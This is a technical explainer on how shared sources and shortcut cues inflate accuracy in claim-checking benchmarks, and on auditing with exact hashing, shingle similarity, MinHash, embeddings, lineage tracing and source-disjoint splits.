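# Shared sources and shortcut cues in test sets for automated claim checking: how they inflate accuracy and how to audit for them

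## What claim checkers are tested on and how a test leaks

Automated claim checking uses a machine to decide whether a statement is true, or at least whether a given text supports it. Fact-checkers want it because there are so many viral claims, and developers of language models want it to find errors in their models' answers. A language model now usually does the checking. Researchers measure its accuracy on benchmarks, which are collections of statements that people have already labeled. The measured accuracy can be too high if the test statements share sources with the statements the model learned from, or if their wording alone reveals the correct label.

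The *claim* is the statement to check, and the *evidence* is the text that the system is given, or finds, to judge it. The *verdict* is the label the system must predict, such as supported, refuted or not enough evidence. A *verifier* is any model that takes a claim, with or without evidence, and returns a verdict. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese benchmark in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. One of its claims is "Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee". According to the evidence, ambulance users currently pay nothing, so the correct verdict is refuted. The record is dated 15 February 2026 because Japan could introduce a fee later, which would change the verdict.

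How a dataset leaks depends a good deal on where its claims came from. In *A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification*, Zerong, Li and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 newly built datasets and found three common ways of building them. Some teams collect real claims from social media, speeches or the archives of fact-checking organisations and then search for evidence. Others start from a text, often Wikipedia, and have people or language models write true and false claims about it. A third group reuses claims and evidence from an older dataset. *Source* can therefore mean the document behind a claim, the publisher of that document, or the fact-check article that supplied the verdict, and two records can share one of these without sharing the rest.

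### What a held-out score estimates

Developers divide a dataset into a training part for teaching the verifier, a validation part for choosing settings, and a test part that they hold back until the end. This division is called the *split*. The score on the test part estimates how often the verifier will be right about claims and sources it has not yet seen.

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, puts the gap between the two into symbols. The setting is a neighbouring task, news reliability, in which a classifier labels whole articles as real or fake, but the argument carries over. The error rate in use is

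$$R_{\text{dep}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(d,y)\sim P_{\text{dep}}}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(d)\neq y]\big]$$

where $d$ is a document, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the classifier and $P_{\text{dep}}$ the distribution of documents that the classifier will meet in use. A benchmark's test part gives the same average over a different distribution, $P_{\text{bench}}$, and one can trust it as an estimate only if the two distributions are close. Adding more records from the same benchmark does not help. It yields a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

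*Inflation* is the part of a measured score that would disappear if the leak were closed and nothing else changed. Keeping everything else the same is hard because removing the leaky records often changes the test's difficulty. A score can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to leakage. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found 117 wrong labels and 159 items without a clear answer in a pool of 1,749 taken from 14 benchmarks. After they corrected the labels and dropped the unclear items, one verifier fell from second to fifth place among nine.

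### Accuracy, macro-F1 and AUC

*Accuracy* is the share of test records on which the verifier returns the correct verdict. It means little without the *majority-class baseline*, the accuracy of a rule that always returns the most frequent verdict. If a test set has three verdicts in equal numbers, that rule scores about 33%. The rule scores far higher on AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims with evidence from the web. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) uses 2,554 AVeriTeC claims, of which 1,735 are refuted, so always answering "refuted" gives an accuracy of 67.9%.

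*Macro-F1* exposes such a program. It is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each verdict, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of records given that verdict that deserve it) and recall (the share of records deserving that verdict that receive it). The always-refuted rule has precision 0.679 and recall 1 on refuted claims, so its F1 on them is 0.809. Its F1 on supported claims is zero, which makes its macro-F1 0.405. When Lu and Setiawan had the language model Qwen3-14B judge the same claims without evidence, its accuracy was 0.710, only three points above the rule's, but its macro-F1 was 0.640, more than twenty points above the rule's. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* that the same model's accuracy and macro-F1 can differ by up to 20 points when verdicts are unevenly distributed.

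*AUC*, the area under the ROC curve, applies to verifiers that return a score instead of only a verdict. It is the probability that a randomly chosen record of one class receives a higher score than a randomly chosen record of the other, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it is useful for testing whether a feature carries a signal about the verdict, but it is a poor measure of whether the verdicts a system returns are right. When Verma trained a news classifier on some topics and tested it on others, AUC stayed high while F1 for the fake class fell from 0.99 to 0.81.

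### Two ways for a test to leak

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as "a spurious relationship between the independent variables and the target variable" that arises from data collection, sampling or pre-processing. In claim checking, this covers anything that helps a verifier reach the right verdict on the test but won't be available when it checks new claims. Two kinds call for different remedies.

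*Source overlap* occurs when records in the training and test sets come from the same source or from nearly identical ones. For example, a fact-check article about ambulance fees might yield two records, and a random split might put one in the training set and the other in the test set. If the two claims are *near-duplicates*, texts that differ only in small edits, formatting or light paraphrase, a verifier that has memorised the training record will get the test record right without checking the claim. The remedy is a *source-disjoint split*, which keeps all records from the same source in one set.

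Whether overlap counts as a leak depends on what the score is meant to support. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a study on tissue images whose training and test parts contained the same patients, although the goal was to predict gene mutations in new patients. They make an exception for cases where the scientific claim is about data with the same dependence. By that reasoning, a team whose verifier will only be used on three newspapers can fairly test it on those newspapers, but not on articles used in training. The exception does not apply to a team that reports accuracy on claims in general.

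A *shortcut cue* is a feature that predicts the verdict in the dataset but has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Negation words and answer length are typical examples. A model can use such a cue even when no test record is related to a training record, because the pattern runs through the whole dataset and appears on both sides of any split. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) measures how strong these patterns can get by giving a simple logistic classifier six surface features of the text. On HaluEval QA, a benchmark for the neighbouring task of hallucination detection, the classifier reaches an AUC of 0.973, largely because correct and made-up answers differ in word count. It reaches 0.715 on TruthfulQA, another test of truthfulness, and 0.509 on the common-sense benchmark PIQA, which is barely better than chance. Reuse spreads the problem to later benchmarks. HaluBench, for example, copies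 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples word for word from HaluEval QA, labels included.

Verma's news corpus has both shared sources and shortcut cues. It combines about 21,000 genuine articles from the news agency Reuters with about 23,000 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Under a plain random split, 19.4% of the test articles also occur verbatim in the training part. Removing the duplicates lowers F1 by only 0.70 points. Removing the agency's name as well brings the total loss to 1.21 points and leaves F1 at 0.981. Most of the remaining signal is house style, which removing duplicates leaves intact. A model given only the article's subject tag scores a perfect 1.000, since the two classes have no tag in common. Because every genuine article comes from Reuters, the publisher is both a shared source and a cue, and a publisher-disjoint split is impossible for that class.

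### Where these worries come from

Researchers first documented shortcut cues on a large scale in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a standard dataset, to fit requested labels. In 2018 Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% right, while always choosing the most common label (the majority class) would have got 34%. Workers had often used "nobody" or "no" in contradictions and had made entailed sentences short and generic. Established models that scored around 85% on the full test dropped to about 70% on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The same year Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues,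 in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar experiment on ten datasets and beat the majority class on six. On one of them the hypothesis-only model also beat the best published result. The *partial-input baseline* follows their method by giving a model only part of the input, for instance the claim without the evidence, and measuring how well it can guess the verdict.

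*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset that set the pattern for claim checking. Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, which produced 185,445 claims. Most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", so the team redesigned the interface to highlight and discourage such edits. They also made sure that each Wikipedia page used for writing claims fell into only one part of the split. This kept the pages separate, but the annotators' habits remained in both the training and test claims. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reported that a model that saw only the claim got 61.7% right. FEVER's official score counts a verdict of supported or refuted only if the system also returns the right evidence sentences. This rules out pure guessing, but a system can still find the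 right sentences and then take its verdict from the wording of the claim.

Leakage also occurs outside language research. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey found it in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list that grew out of the survey, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 30 fields and 648 papers. In the survey authors' own case study, on predicting civil wars, leakage changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Complex models had seemed far superior to decades-old logistic regression, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors.

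### What overlap means for each kind of verifier

A *fine-tuned* verifier adjusts its weights on labelled claims, so it is the type most exposed to direct overlap between training and test data. An auditor should check the data it was actually trained on, which may not be the benchmark's training split. For example, Seo and colleagues describe MiniCheck 7B as a general language model that its developers fine-tuned on 14,000 examples from an inference dataset and 21,000 synthetic ones. To rule out overlap, an auditor has to compare those 35,000 examples with the test set. A model can also learn shortcut cues during fine-tuning.

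A *prompted* verifier is a general model that follows instructions, with no change to its weights. Labelled data affects it only through its developers' choices. They may put solved examples (demonstrations) in the prompt, try several wordings and keep the best, or set the threshold, the score above which a claim counts as "supported". If they make those choices using records that share sources with the test, they introduce some overlap with it. Seo and colleagues wrote nine demonstrations by hand, which avoids copying from the benchmark, and found that demonstrations helped eleven of twelve models.

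The choice of threshold can substantially change a checker's score. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports lower scores for specialised fact-checkers when their thresholds are not tuned. In Verma's test on new topics, using the test labels to choose the best possible threshold would have raised F1 from 0.81 to 0.89. Separately, a test can leak through a prompted model's *parametric knowledge*, which is what it remembers from pretraining, and no split of the benchmark controls for this.

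A leaky benchmark can distort comparisons between kinds of verifier, because some can exploit the leak more than others. Usmanova and colleagues tested several kinds on ClimateCheck, which matches climate claims from social media with scientific abstracts. Fine-tuned classifiers that saw only the claim reached an accuracy of about 0.62. They beat prompted models and the two best systems from a 2025 claim-checking competition, which retrieved evidence. Usmanova and colleagues attribute much of this to poor retrieval, but they also suspect that the claims' wording is unusually informative about the verdict. Both probably contribute, and either would make the result weak evidence that the claim-only classifiers are better at checking claims.

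A *retrieval* system searches for its own evidence, so it may find the source of the test item. If a claim comes from a fact-checking site, a search will usually find the article with the ruling. That article is *leaked evidence*, meaning evidence that states or depends on the verdict. A source-disjoint split doesn't prevent this, because the leak happens during testing. Developers restrict the search instead. *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a system that accepts only *point-in-time evidence*, meaning documents older than the claim. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) combines a date filter with a block on more than 150 fact-checking domains.

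The size of the effect varies. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a neighbouring task, medical question answering, with systems that search the web on their own. For nearly a quarter of the questions in one older benchmark, the answer could turn up in the search results, and the resulting inflation was up to 4% across the paper's benchmarks. On AVeriTeC, Lu and Setiawan found accuracy 6.3 points higher with the full evidence pool than with point-in-time evidence, but they attribute only 3.1 of those points to hindsight. Their date filter also removed pages whose publication date they could not recover, which left the verifier with less to read, and that part of the gap is not inflation.

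## Finding sources that appear on both sides of a split

To find source overlap, an auditor searches the training data for records that come from the same source as each test record. The auditor looks first for identical text, which is the easiest sign to check, and then for near-duplicates. The last step is to examine *lineage*, the history of how one record came from another or both came from the same document.

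### Which fields to compare

An auditor should compare the records one field at a time.

| Field | How to compare it | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Claim text | Exact match, near-duplicate search, embeddings | The same claim, or a reworded copy |
| Evidence text | Exact match, near-duplicate search, containment | Several claims about one document |
| URL | Exact match after cleaning | The same page, even if the excerpts differ |
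| Publisher | Domain name | Shared house style |
| Fact-check article | URL, or the text of the ruling | One article supplied both verdicts |
| Underlying event | Names and dates, then human reading | The same facts settle both claims |

A shared publisher is the weakest of these signs, because two claims based on the same large newspaper usually have nothing else in common. House style can still reveal the verdict, though, as it did in Verma's Reuters corpus.

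The amount of overlap depends heavily on the unit of counting, so an overlap figure means little without its unit and denominator. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) audits a related task, in which models predict how people rate image captions. Almost half of the samples in one test collection, Composite, show an image that also appears in the training part of another collection, Spica, but only one of those samples is a full duplicate. In another collection, Polaris, 68.4% of the test samples also occur in Spica's training part, but the figure falls to 32% when one counts pairs, because the collections store their ratings differently.

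The same audit compared each collection with its own training part and found 2.2% overlap for Spica and none for the others. The other duplicates appeared only across collections. Claim checking is open to the same problem because developers often pool datasets. Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DecomposeRL*, trained a claim verifier on records from the training parts of 14 datasets, including SciFact and PUBHEALTH. CARE-XAI, a biomedical benchmark, also draws on both, so anyone who wanted to test that verifier on CARE-XAI would first have to compare the two sets of records.

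### Exact matching

Before comparing texts, the auditor *normalises* them by removing differences that don't matter, such as capital letters, double spaces, quotation mark styles and a final full stop. URLs need the same treatment. AVeriTeC stores a page's original address next to the address of its archived copy, so one page will look like two sources unless the auditor strips the archive's prefix. Normalising too much can remove differences that do matter. If a program deletes everything except letters, a claim about 2% and an otherwise identical claim about 20% become the same string.

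A *hash function* then turns each normalised text into a short code of fixed length. Identical texts always get the same code, and with a good function such as SHA-256, different texts practically never do. The auditor can look up each test code in a list of training codes, which is fast even for millions of records. Missing data can cause false matches or hide real ones. Two records without evidence will match each other, and a training file that failed to load will produce no matches, which looks like a clean result. *Arya Forge* (2026), a system for auditing financial training data, rejects empty or missing training files for this reason.

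Exact matching was enough to expose most of the known overlap in CARE-XAI, a benchmark that merges five biomedical and health datasets into 17,803 records. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) audited the benchmark's official split. Of the 1,752 test rows, 9 (0.5%) share their claim exactly with a record on the other side of the split, while 588 (33.6%) share their evidence exactly, so an audit that compared only claims would have missed most of the overlap. The paper's stricter filter, which works on groups of records with common evidence, removed 591 rows, only three more than exact matching on evidence had found.

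The likely reason is that one medical abstract can serve as evidence for several claims, which their writers deliberately word differently, and a random split then scatters those claims across both sides. Matching on identifiers would not have been safe either, since some of the merged datasets reuse claim identifiers.

Shared evidence doesn't always help the verifier, because an abstract can support one claim and contradict another. A useful audit also records how often matched records have the same verdict, since a model that has only memorised "this abstract goes with supported" gains only when the verdicts agree. In CARE-XAI the gain seems modest, as removing the 591 rows lowered average macro-F1 by less than 0.04 for every type of system.

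### Near-duplicates and word shingles

Hashing fails as soon as one word changes. The usual remedy is to cut each text into *shingles*, overlapping sequences of $k$ words or characters, and to measure how many shingles two texts share. The *Jaccard similarity* of two sets of shingles $A$ and $B$ is the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

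Suppose the claim "Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee", from the Japanese benchmark, has a copy in which "usually" replaces "normally". Each has nine words and so seven three-word shingles. Three contain the changed word, and the other four ("calling an ambulance", "an ambulance in", "ambulance in Japan" and "incurs a fee") occur in both texts. The union has 7 + 7 − 4 = 10 shingles, so the similarity is 4/10 = 0.4.

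That is a low score for two sentences that say the same thing, and it is far below the cut-off of 0.8 that many audits use. Lu and Setiawan, for instance, used 0.8 when they removed near-identical text from AVeriTeC. The score is low because claims are short. If one word in the middle of an $n$-word text is replaced, the similarity with $k$-word shingles is $(n-2k+1)/(n+1)$, assuming that no shingle repeats. To stay at 0.8 after a single replacement, a text needs at least 29 words with three-word shingles and 49 with five-word shingles. Some audits of training data use 13-word shingles, which suit long documents. Most short claims have no 13-word shingle, so an auditor who uses that setting for claims will find nothing and may conclude that the data is clean.

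The textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* recommends making $k$ large enough that any given shingle is unlikely to appear in any given document. It suggests five characters for emails and nine for long documents such as research articles. Characters are often the better unit for claims. The two ambulance claims score about 0.65 instead of 0.4 with sequences of seven characters, the length used in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Measures can also be combined, as in *Prompt2Skill* (2026), which flags two questions of at least eight tokens (words or pieces of words) if their five-token shingles reach a similarity of 0.8, or if their characters match at a ratio of 0.9 and their lengths are similar.

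Jaccard similarity also misses short texts inside long ones. If a record's evidence is a 100-shingle excerpt from an article with 1,000 shingles, the similarity is only 0.1, although every word of the excerpt comes from the article. *Containment*, the share of the shorter text's shingles that occur in the longer one, would be 1. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports this problem in a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918. After near-duplicates were removed by Jaccard similarity, about 6% of 2,944 documents sampled for the held-out side were still at least half contained in the training side. Evidence fields in claim checking are often excerpts, so containment is probably the more useful measure for them.

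### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

CARE-XAI has 14,254 training rows and 1,752 test rows, which form about 25 million training-test pairs. An ordinary computer can compare them all. With hundreds of thousands of records, there are billions of pairs, and the auditor needs a method that avoids comparing every one.

*MinHash* replaces each text's set of shingles with a short list of numbers. It puts all the shingles in the data in a random order and gives each text a MinHash value, which is the position of the first shingle in that order that the text contains. Every shingle in the union of two texts' sets is equally likely to come first, and the texts get the same value exactly when they share the shingle that does. The probability that their values match therefore equals their Jaccard similarity, as *Finding Similar Items II* (Schönhuth, 2023) explains. Repeating this with many random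 orders gives each text its list of numbers, called a *signature*, and the fraction of values that match between two signatures estimates the texts' similarity.

*Locality-sensitive hashing* (LSH) saves the auditor from comparing every pair of signatures. It cuts each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ values and compares two texts only if they agree on all the values in at least one band. If their similarity is $s$, they agree on a whole band with probability $s^r$. They fail to agree on any band with probability $(1-s^r)^b$, so the chance that the method proposes the pair is

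$$P(\text{candidate}) = 1-(1-s^r)^b$$

With $b = 20$ bands of $r = 5$ values, a pair at $s = 0.8$ agrees on a given band with probability $0.8^5 \approx 0.328$. It disagrees on all 20 with probability $0.672^{20} \approx 0.0004$, so it becomes a candidate with probability 0.9996. At $s = 0.5$ this probability is 0.47, and at $s = 0.3$ it is 0.05. It rises fastest near $s = (1/b)^{1/r}$, which is 0.55 here.

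A program can then compute the exact similarity of each proposed pair and discard those below the cut-off. This removes the false candidates, but it can't recover a pair that the method never proposed, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* points out. *Wieszcz-XIX* used 8 bands of 8 values with a cut-off of 0.8. At that similarity the formula gives a probability of only 0.77, so the method would miss almost a quarter of the pairs right at the cut-off. Cutting the same 64 values into 16 bands of 4 would have raised the probability to 0.9998. The method would then also propose 64% of pairs at similarity 0.5, compared with 3% before, and the program would have more pairs to check. An auditor should accept that extra work for a test set of a few thousand claims, where it is small.

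### Embeddings for paraphrases

Shingles can't recognise a paraphrase that shares few word sequences with the original. An *embedding* model turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, such that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

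The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way. In CARE-XAI, Deka and Singh found 360 near-duplicate pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more. One row can belong to several pairs, so the number of pairs can't be added to the 588 rows with identical evidence.

Roy Dipta and colleagues combined the two methods. They removed a training claim if it matched a held-out claim at a Jaccard similarity of 0.7 or a cosine of 0.90, because they expected shingles to miss paraphrases. Their thresholds look odd for preventing leakage, since they used a stricter cosine threshold of 0.70 within the training data to keep it varied. A training claim with a cosine of 0.8 to a test claim could therefore stay, even though the same similarity to another training claim would have led to its removal. They chose the higher value to preserve the distribution of the held-out claims, which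 is reasonable but leaves room for paraphrases of test claims in the training set. The filter also compares only the claims, which, as CARE-XAI shows, may leave most of the shared sources in place.

### Setting the threshold by hand

Published audits mostly use similarity thresholds from earlier work, and these can be badly wrong. A Jaccard similarity of 0.8 means something different for five-word shingles than for three-word shingles, and a cosine similarity of 0.90 from one embedding model is not comparable with 0.90 from another. It is better to label some pairs and use them to choose the threshold.

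The auditor sorts candidate pairs into bands by similarity, draws perhaps 50 from each band, and has two people decide whether the records in each pair come from the same source. The labellers should not see the similarity score. Suppose this gives the following (invented) result:

| Cosine similarity | Pairs in the band | Same source, out of 50 labelled | Estimated true matches |
|---|---|---|---|
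| 0.95 to 1.00 | 100 | 48 | 96 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 300 | 35 | 210 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 1,000 | 10 | 200 |

At a threshold of 0.95, 96% of the flagged pairs would be true matches, but they would include only 96 of an estimated 506 matches, or 19%. At 0.90, about three quarters of the flagged pairs would be true matches, and they would include 60% of all matches. A threshold of 0.85 would find all the matches in the table, but nearly two thirds of the flagged pairs would be false alarms. Pairs below 0.85 need to be sampled too, because there are so many that even a tiny share of true matches would mean many missed matches.

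The best threshold depends on how the matches will be used. If they are used only to keep related records on the same side of a split, the threshold can be low, since a false match just keeps two unrelated records together. Reporting the overlap as a finding requires either high precision or reading the flagged pairs. In both cases, auditors should choose the threshold before seeing how it changes a verifier's score. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, registered its thresholds before the audit ran.

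Labelled pairs give little information about matches that the search never proposed. An auditor can estimate these by planting edited copies of some test records in the training data and counting how many the detector finds. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a biology benchmark, reports such a test with 500 synthetic edits of each type. Its audit found no exact or near match between 6,077 test questions and 548,390 training questions, and it warns that the search method does not detect paraphrases. The reliability of a zero result depends on the detector's hit rate, which planted edits measure only for the kinds of change the auditor thought to include.

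### Tracing lineage

A dataset's history sometimes reveals links that comparing texts would miss. The clearest measurement comes from a different task, sorting Reddit posts by mental-health topic. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) studied a corpus of 149,195 original posts and 113,081 copies altered by swapping in synonyms and deleting random words, a common way to enlarge small classes. Under a random split, MinHash with five-word shingles and a cut-off of 0.8 flagged 29.1% of the 26,228 test records. Tracing each record's lineage showed that 50.2% of them had a parent, a copy or a sibling in the training set.

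Deleting the flagged records, the usual response to the first figure, would still have left overlap with the training set. Boulila and colleagues checked the 18,606 records that would have remained and found that 5,588 of them, or 30.0%, still had a relative in training. Nearly all of these were reworded copies whose edits changed enough shingles to keep them under the cut-off.

The corpus did not record which post each copy came from, so the lineage figures are estimates. Boulila and colleagues treated the most similar original in the same class as the parent. They measured similarity with TF-IDF, which compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight but ignores word order. The median similarity was above 0.98 in every class, so most copies clearly had a close original, even if the method sometimes picked the wrong one among near-identical posts. Only about 1% of all copies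 scored below roughly 0.85, so most of the copies that the shingles missed must have kept nearly all their important words. Scattered edits break up word sequences much faster than they change vocabulary, so a simple comparison that ignores word order may catch many of the copies that five-word shingles miss.

Claim-checking datasets such as FEVER, with its altered claims, contain many such derivatives. So does HALLMARK, a benchmark for tools that check citations. Each record is a bibliographic entry, and the fabricated ones are mostly real entries with something changed, such as one word of the title. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) traced fabricated entries to the papers behind them by digital object identifier (DOI) or normalised title. Of the 244 fabricated entries in the hidden test set, 109 match a valid entry in the public data, 70 in the development part and 39 in the public test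 part. There are no such matches in either direction between the two public parts, which contain 606 and 519 fabricated entries.

Surprisingly, the overlap is in the hidden set, which developers usually keep hidden to make it the most trustworthy. The count could be too low, because fewer than half of the valid entries have a DOI, and an entry with an altered title and no DOI would be hard to trace. The effect of the overlap on scores is less clear than in CARE-XAI, because the matched records have opposite labels. A tool that has memorised the real entry might detect the changed word, or it might match the entry to the familiar paper and accept it. Kim and colleagues conclude that the hidden set measures robustness to new alterations of partly familiar papers.

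An outside auditor usually has to infer which source each record came from, but a benchmark's builders can make this unnecessary by storing the source's identifier when they create the record.

### False alarms and opposite verdicts

Similarity scores can also be too high. When *INFUSER* (2026) compared its document pool with a large public training set, a looser search found some matches, but manual inspection showed that they were stock phrases from the same family of textbooks. Boulila and colleagues found templated texts among the few posts still flagged after they split the data by lineage. In claim checking, the typical case is a set of claims from different sources that share a template, such as "The unemployment rate in Ohio fell in March", with only the state, direction and month changed. Ignoring shingles that occur in many records helps, because any one shingle is supposed to be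 rare.

Negation is harder to handle. If the ambulance claim becomes "Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs no fee", two of its seven three-word shingles change and five remain, so the similarity is 5/9, or 0.56. Replacing "normally" with "usually", which is harmless, gave only 0.4. The claim with the opposite verdict therefore looks more similar to the original than the paraphrase does. Seven-character sequences give the same order, with 0.78 for the negation and 0.65 for the paraphrase. Embeddings are prone to the same mistake, since a negated sentence keeps its topic and almost all its words.

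Whether this is an error depends on the purpose. An auditor looking for shared sources is right to flag the two claims, because they do share one. But deleting one as a duplicate would be wrong, because the pair tests whether a verifier notices the "no". *Arya Forge* rejects a record as a near-duplicate only if the financial figures in both texts agree and come in the same order, so it keeps records that differ in a value or sign. An auditor could apply the same rule to negation words. The rule for figures can keep some duplicates, because it treats two ways of writing the same number as different.

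### Syndicated stories and repeated claims

News agencies make the publisher field unreliable for finding shared sources. Many newspapers may carry the same Associated Press story on their sites, and *Finding Similar Items* describes how each paper cuts paragraphs, adds its own and surrounds the text with links and advertisements. The copies have different URLs, publishers and hashes, so a split that keeps publishers apart can still put the same story on both sides. To match such copies, the chapter describes shingles made of a very common word, such as "the" or "for", and the two words after it. These common words appear much more often in prose than in advertisements, so the comparison depends mostly on the article itself. For evidence taken from news sites, an auditor should combine this method with a containment test, because a newspaper may have printed only half of the story.

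Claims that several fact-checkers have examined are harder to match. One organisation might quote the ambulance rumour as above, and another as "You have to pay for an ambulance in Japan". These two versions share two of twelve three-word shingles, a similarity of 0.17. Each has its own article, URL and publisher, and perhaps its own rating scale. Comparing embeddings of the claims may reveal the pair, and comparing the evidence may too, if both articles link to the same government page. Cases where one ruling covers several differently worded claims are easier to detect, by comparing the text of the rulings. Lu and Setiawan did this for their chronological split of AVeriTeC and removed 11 records whose verdict text also occurred in the training set.

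Two claims can also depend on the same event without sharing any text or link. A program can shortlist such pairs by names and dates, but a person has to decide whether the event is the same. That person needs a narrow definition of "event" before starting, such as one speech, one court ruling or one published statistic. If the whole COVID-19 pandemic counts as one event, a large share of recent health claims will match each other, and the matches won't show the auditor which claims can reveal another's verdict.

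## Building splits that share no source

Once an auditor knows which records share a source, the benchmark's builder can keep those records on the same side of the split. A random split tends to scatter them. Suppose that $m$ claims rest on the same document and that the builder puts each record into the training part with probability 0.8. A test claim from this group has $m-1$ siblings, and each of them stays out of training with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one sibling is in training is therefore

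$$1 - 0.2^{\,m-1}$$

If 80% of records are randomly assigned to training, the chance that a test claim shares its document with at least one training claim is 80% when each document has two claims, 96% when it has three and 99.2% when it has four. A smaller training set doesn't help much. With half the records in training, the chance is still 75% for documents with three claims. Groups of this size are common. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, a benchmark built from research papers. Its 1,409 claims cite 741 abstracts, or about two claims per abstract.

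### From records to components

The builder has to divide up the sources first and let the records follow. This would be trivial if every record had one source, but many have several, and these records tie their sources together. The usual procedure handles this with a graph:

1. Make a node for every record and every source, and link each record to all its sources.
2. Find the *connected components*, which are the sets of nodes that one can reach from each other by following links.
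3. Assign each component as a whole to training, validation or test. Start with the largest, and each time pick the part that is furthest below its targets for size, verdicts and domains (subject areas).
4. Search the finished parts for shared sources once more.

Take six claims and five documents. Claim c1 uses document A, c2 uses A and B, c3 uses B, c4 uses C, c5 uses C and D, and c6 uses E. A program starts with each document in a group of its own and reads the claims in turn, merging the groups of all documents that a claim uses. Claim c2 merges A with B, c5 merges C with D, and the other claims change nothing. This method, called *union-find*, is fast even for millions of records. It leaves three components:

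| Component | Claims | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c1, c2, c3 | A, B |
| 2 | c4, c5 | C, D |
| 3 | c6 | E |

Claims c1 and c3 have no document in common, but they must stay together because each shares a document with c2. If c1 went to training and c3 to test, c2 would share a document with a claim on the other side wherever it went.

The example also shows that the builder may have little choice in how to split the claims. With components of three, two and one claims, an 80/10/10 split is impossible. The only way to make two equal halves is to put component 1 in one half and the remaining two components in the other. If c1, c2 and c3 are all refuted, one half will contain only refuted claims.

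A source node can represent more than one file. If the auditor finds that two articles are near-duplicates, the builder can merge their nodes, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

### BioDivergence, before and after

*BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) provides two splits of the same data, one of which follows this procedure. The task is related to claim checking. A model reads two claims from biomedical abstracts and chooses one of six labels for their relation, such as a direct contradiction or a conflict explained by the studies' different settings. Every record therefore has two sources.

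The earlier version removed only duplicate claim pairs and split 12,500 pairs 70/10/20. Of its 2,500 test rows, 2,340 (93.6%) share at least one abstract with the training set, and 1,299 (52.0%) share both. It also missed some duplicates, since 318 of the 2,445 distinct claim pairs in the test set also occur in the training set.

For the new version, Hossain and colleagues pooled all the records again and found 635 duplicate pair identifiers, 591 of which had conflicting labels. A language model had labelled some records and a simple rule-based program had labelled the others, so when a pair had labels from both, they kept the language model's. This left 11,865 pairs. Within each of the five biomedical domains, they then linked abstracts that occur in the same pair and assigned each connected component to a single split. The splits share no abstract, claim or pair.

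When the training and test copies of a pair have different labels, memorising the training copy lowers a model's score. A builder who only deletes the duplicates from the test set removes the overlap but does not discover that the labels were unreliable.

Hossain and colleagues aimed to divide the new split 70/15/15 between training, validation and test, but got 10,183, 840 and 842 pairs, or about 86/7/7. Large components probably explain part of the gap. The validation and test sets also contain only pairs that the language model labelled, so any component with a rule-based label had to go into training.

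### What to keep apart

The procedure works for any kind of source, so the builder has to decide what counts as a source. The right choice depends on which records the verifier will be used on.

| Records grouped by | Question that the score answers | What training and test can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, with all its variants | Can it judge new claims about familiar documents? | Documents |
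| Document | Can it judge claims about documents it has never seen? | Publishers, events |
| Publisher | Can it handle an outlet that is new to it? | Events, speakers |
| Speaker | Can it judge someone whose record it doesn't know? | Events, documents |
| Event | Can it handle a new story? | Publishers, speakers |
| Date | Can it judge next month's claims? | Everything that recurs |

Grouping by claim is the minimum when a builder makes several records from one claim. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) describes five versions of SciFact that differ in the evidence they attach to claims with too little evidence for a verdict. Its splits keep all versions of a claim, or of a claim and its document, on the same side. Otherwise a model could recognise the claim from training and ignore the evidence. A split by claim alone could still put two different claims about one abstract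 on opposite sides.

Grouping by document is a sensible default for a verifier that judges claims from supplied evidence. For a system that will check politicians' claims, grouping by speaker matters more. If most of one politician's claims in the training set are labeled refuted, the verifier can learn to refute any claim attributed to that politician, and a split that only separates documents won't reveal this. AVeriTeC records the speaker, publisher and date of each claim, so a builder can try several groupings on the same data.

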